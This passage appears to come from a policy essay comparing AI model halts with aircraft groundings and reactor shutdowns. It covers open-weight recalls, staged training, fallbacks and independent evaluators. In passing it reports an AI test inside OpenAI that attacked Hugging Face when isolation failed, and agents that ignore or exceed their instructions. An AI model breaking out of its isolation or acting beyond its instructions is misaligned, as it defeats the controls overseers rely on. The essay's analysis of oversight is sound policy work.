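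California's panel accepted that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. A recall under Article 93 would have the same problem, because the Commission could make large companies stop offering a published model but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

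For openly released models, the only decision a regulator can fully enforce is the one made before release, and none of the aircraft or reactor cases offers a way round this. The most useful precedent is the licensing pause after Three Mile Island, when the NRC withheld permission from reactors that had never run. The FAA can leave some of its caution until later because it can ground aircraft it has already approved, but a regulator of open models should apply that caution before release.

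If someone steals the weights of a model that is otherwise well protected, shutting down the official service would take the model away from customers but leave the thief with a copy. Officials would do better to respond by warning likely victims and inspecting the developer's security.

### Training and internal testing

The July attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, so a power that applied only to models on sale would not have covered it. The remedies in Anthropic's framework all concern deployment. Anthropic sometimes uses that word for models a company runs internally, but the remedies do not clearly extend to a test or a training run.

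California's panel wants to go further, with independent checks throughout training and a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the updated FRONTIER Act also treats recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed ballot initiative would create a commission that could, in limited circumstances, delay expansions of a company's AI capabilities.

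Aviation is a poor guide to what testing to allow during an AI halt. The FAA let Boeing fly the grounded MAX without passengers because a test flight endangered few people, but an AI test can harm people who have no part in it. A closer precedent is Sequoyah 1, a new reactor that the NRC allowed in 1980 to run at up to 5 percent of full power while the agency finished its requirements. The NRC also planned to require its approval before each further stage of Peach Bottom's restart.

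An AI regulator could similarly let a training run proceed in stages and require a test of the model before each one. However, a reactor at 5 percent power physically produces much less heat, while an AI model is limited during training only if its isolation works, and OpenAI's failed in July. Inspectors would therefore have to test the isolation before the run began and the model afterwards.

### Faults that nobody knows how to repair

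Mechanics could replace a cracked pylon bulkhead, and engineers could strengthen a pipe support. But if a model sometimes ignores its instructions, its developer may not know why it does so or how to stop it. A regulator that demanded a complete fix before lifting a halt would in effect be ordering a permanent shutdown, as the German government did in 2011 when it set no conditions for a restart.

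The MAX offers a better approach. Boeing could not make sensors that never fail, so the FAA required software that limited the harm a false reading could do. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to remove its internet access, require a person to approve certain actions, or limit what any one agent can change. The developer would then have to show that the worst remaining failure was tolerable, which is more realistic than showing that the model would never fail.

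Such limits could contain an agent that exceeds its instructions, but they would do little about a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon, because the explanation itself is harmful. The conditions for returning such a model to service have to cover who may use it and how well its filters work. Lutnick limited access in this way in June, when he let trusted organisations have Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5.

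### Dependence on one model, and the air-traffic stop

Customers of a halted AI model may have nothing ready to replace it. Regulators have yielded to this concern before. The NRC let two of the Oconee reactors keep running in 1979 amid warnings of a power shortage, and Japan restarted two reactors at Ōi in 2012 for the same reason. As companies build AI models into more of their work, regulators will find it harder to halt a model.

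The nationwide stop to flights that the FAA ordered on 13 November 2026 shows how preparation can help. Officials said routine work on an old telecommunications line had gone wrong and flooded the agency's network with bad data, which disrupted radar and radio links. Regroup Playbook reports that the stop affected as many as 1.5 million passengers and was the longest of its kind since the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all of them landed safely over four hours because controllers and crews already had procedures for clearing the sky without their usual data.

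Some people doubted the official explanation. Three days earlier, the FAA had introduced SMART, an $875 million planning system that uses AI, nationwide. The New Republic's *Trump Demands More Money to Fix Flight Issues* quotes an airline analyst who thought it implausible that one router could take down a national network. The Homeland Security secretary and the company that built SMART said the system was not involved. The fallback procedures worked whichever account is right, because controllers could land the aircraft without knowing the cause.

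The FAA runs air traffic control itself, so it did not need to persuade a manufacturer or defend its evidence to a court, an advantage it lacks when it grounds an aircraft type. But without the fallbacks, stopping the system would have been dangerous, and officials would have had a strong reason to keep using data they did not trust.

Fallbacks also change the cost comparison in the previous section. If they cut the daily cost of a halt by three-quarters, a halt becomes worthwhile at a quarter of the accident risk otherwise needed. They do not remove the cost entirely, and passengers were still stranded in November.

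A customer of an AI company could keep an older model or a second supplier ready, and have staff practise doing the most important work without either. The June order was probably less damaging because Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models. An order could also allow a short period for tasks in progress, as the 2019 order let a MAX already in the air continue to its next planned landing.

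A fallback helps only if it does not share the fault of the system it replaces. In 1979 a single programming error had weakened both the reactors' main pipes and the emergency systems meant to back them up. In 2025 the FAA extended its MD-11 grounding to the DC-10 because the two had similar pylons. A hospital whose main and reserve models come from one developer could lose both on the same day. California's panel would make developers demonstrate that they can shut a model down, but customers also need to rehearse working without it.

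### Evidence that only the developer has

Boeing supplied most of the data on the MAX, FirstEnergy misled the NRC about its inspections at Davis-Besse, and Hamaoka's owner manipulated its earthquake calculations for years. An AI developer controls even more of the evidence, because a crash leaves wreckage that investigators can examine, while the record of what an AI agent did is usually on the developer's computers.

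Outside evaluators are the main remedy in both American proposals. Anthropic's proposal would give them a developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and let them publish their disagreements. But the developer would normally choose its evaluator. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of the auditing organisation METR, who says auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. California's panel suggests the state could assign auditors instead, and Anthropic suggests random assignment in high-stakes cases. Either method would be stricter than the arrangement at Millstone, where the owner hired the reviewers and the NRC approved them.

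Independent evaluators can still be misled if the developer selects what they see. Hamaoka's owner showed the regulator 20 genuine simulations and left out the others. An AI developer could do the same with test results, so evaluators need the complete record of every run, including the abandoned ones.

Even complete records may not reveal what employees know. Insiders exposed the problems at Peach Bottom, Millstone and Hamaoka. California's panel wants to extend the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. The second Peach Bottom case supports that change, because the guard who was suspended after filming his sleeping colleagues in 2007 worked for a contractor.
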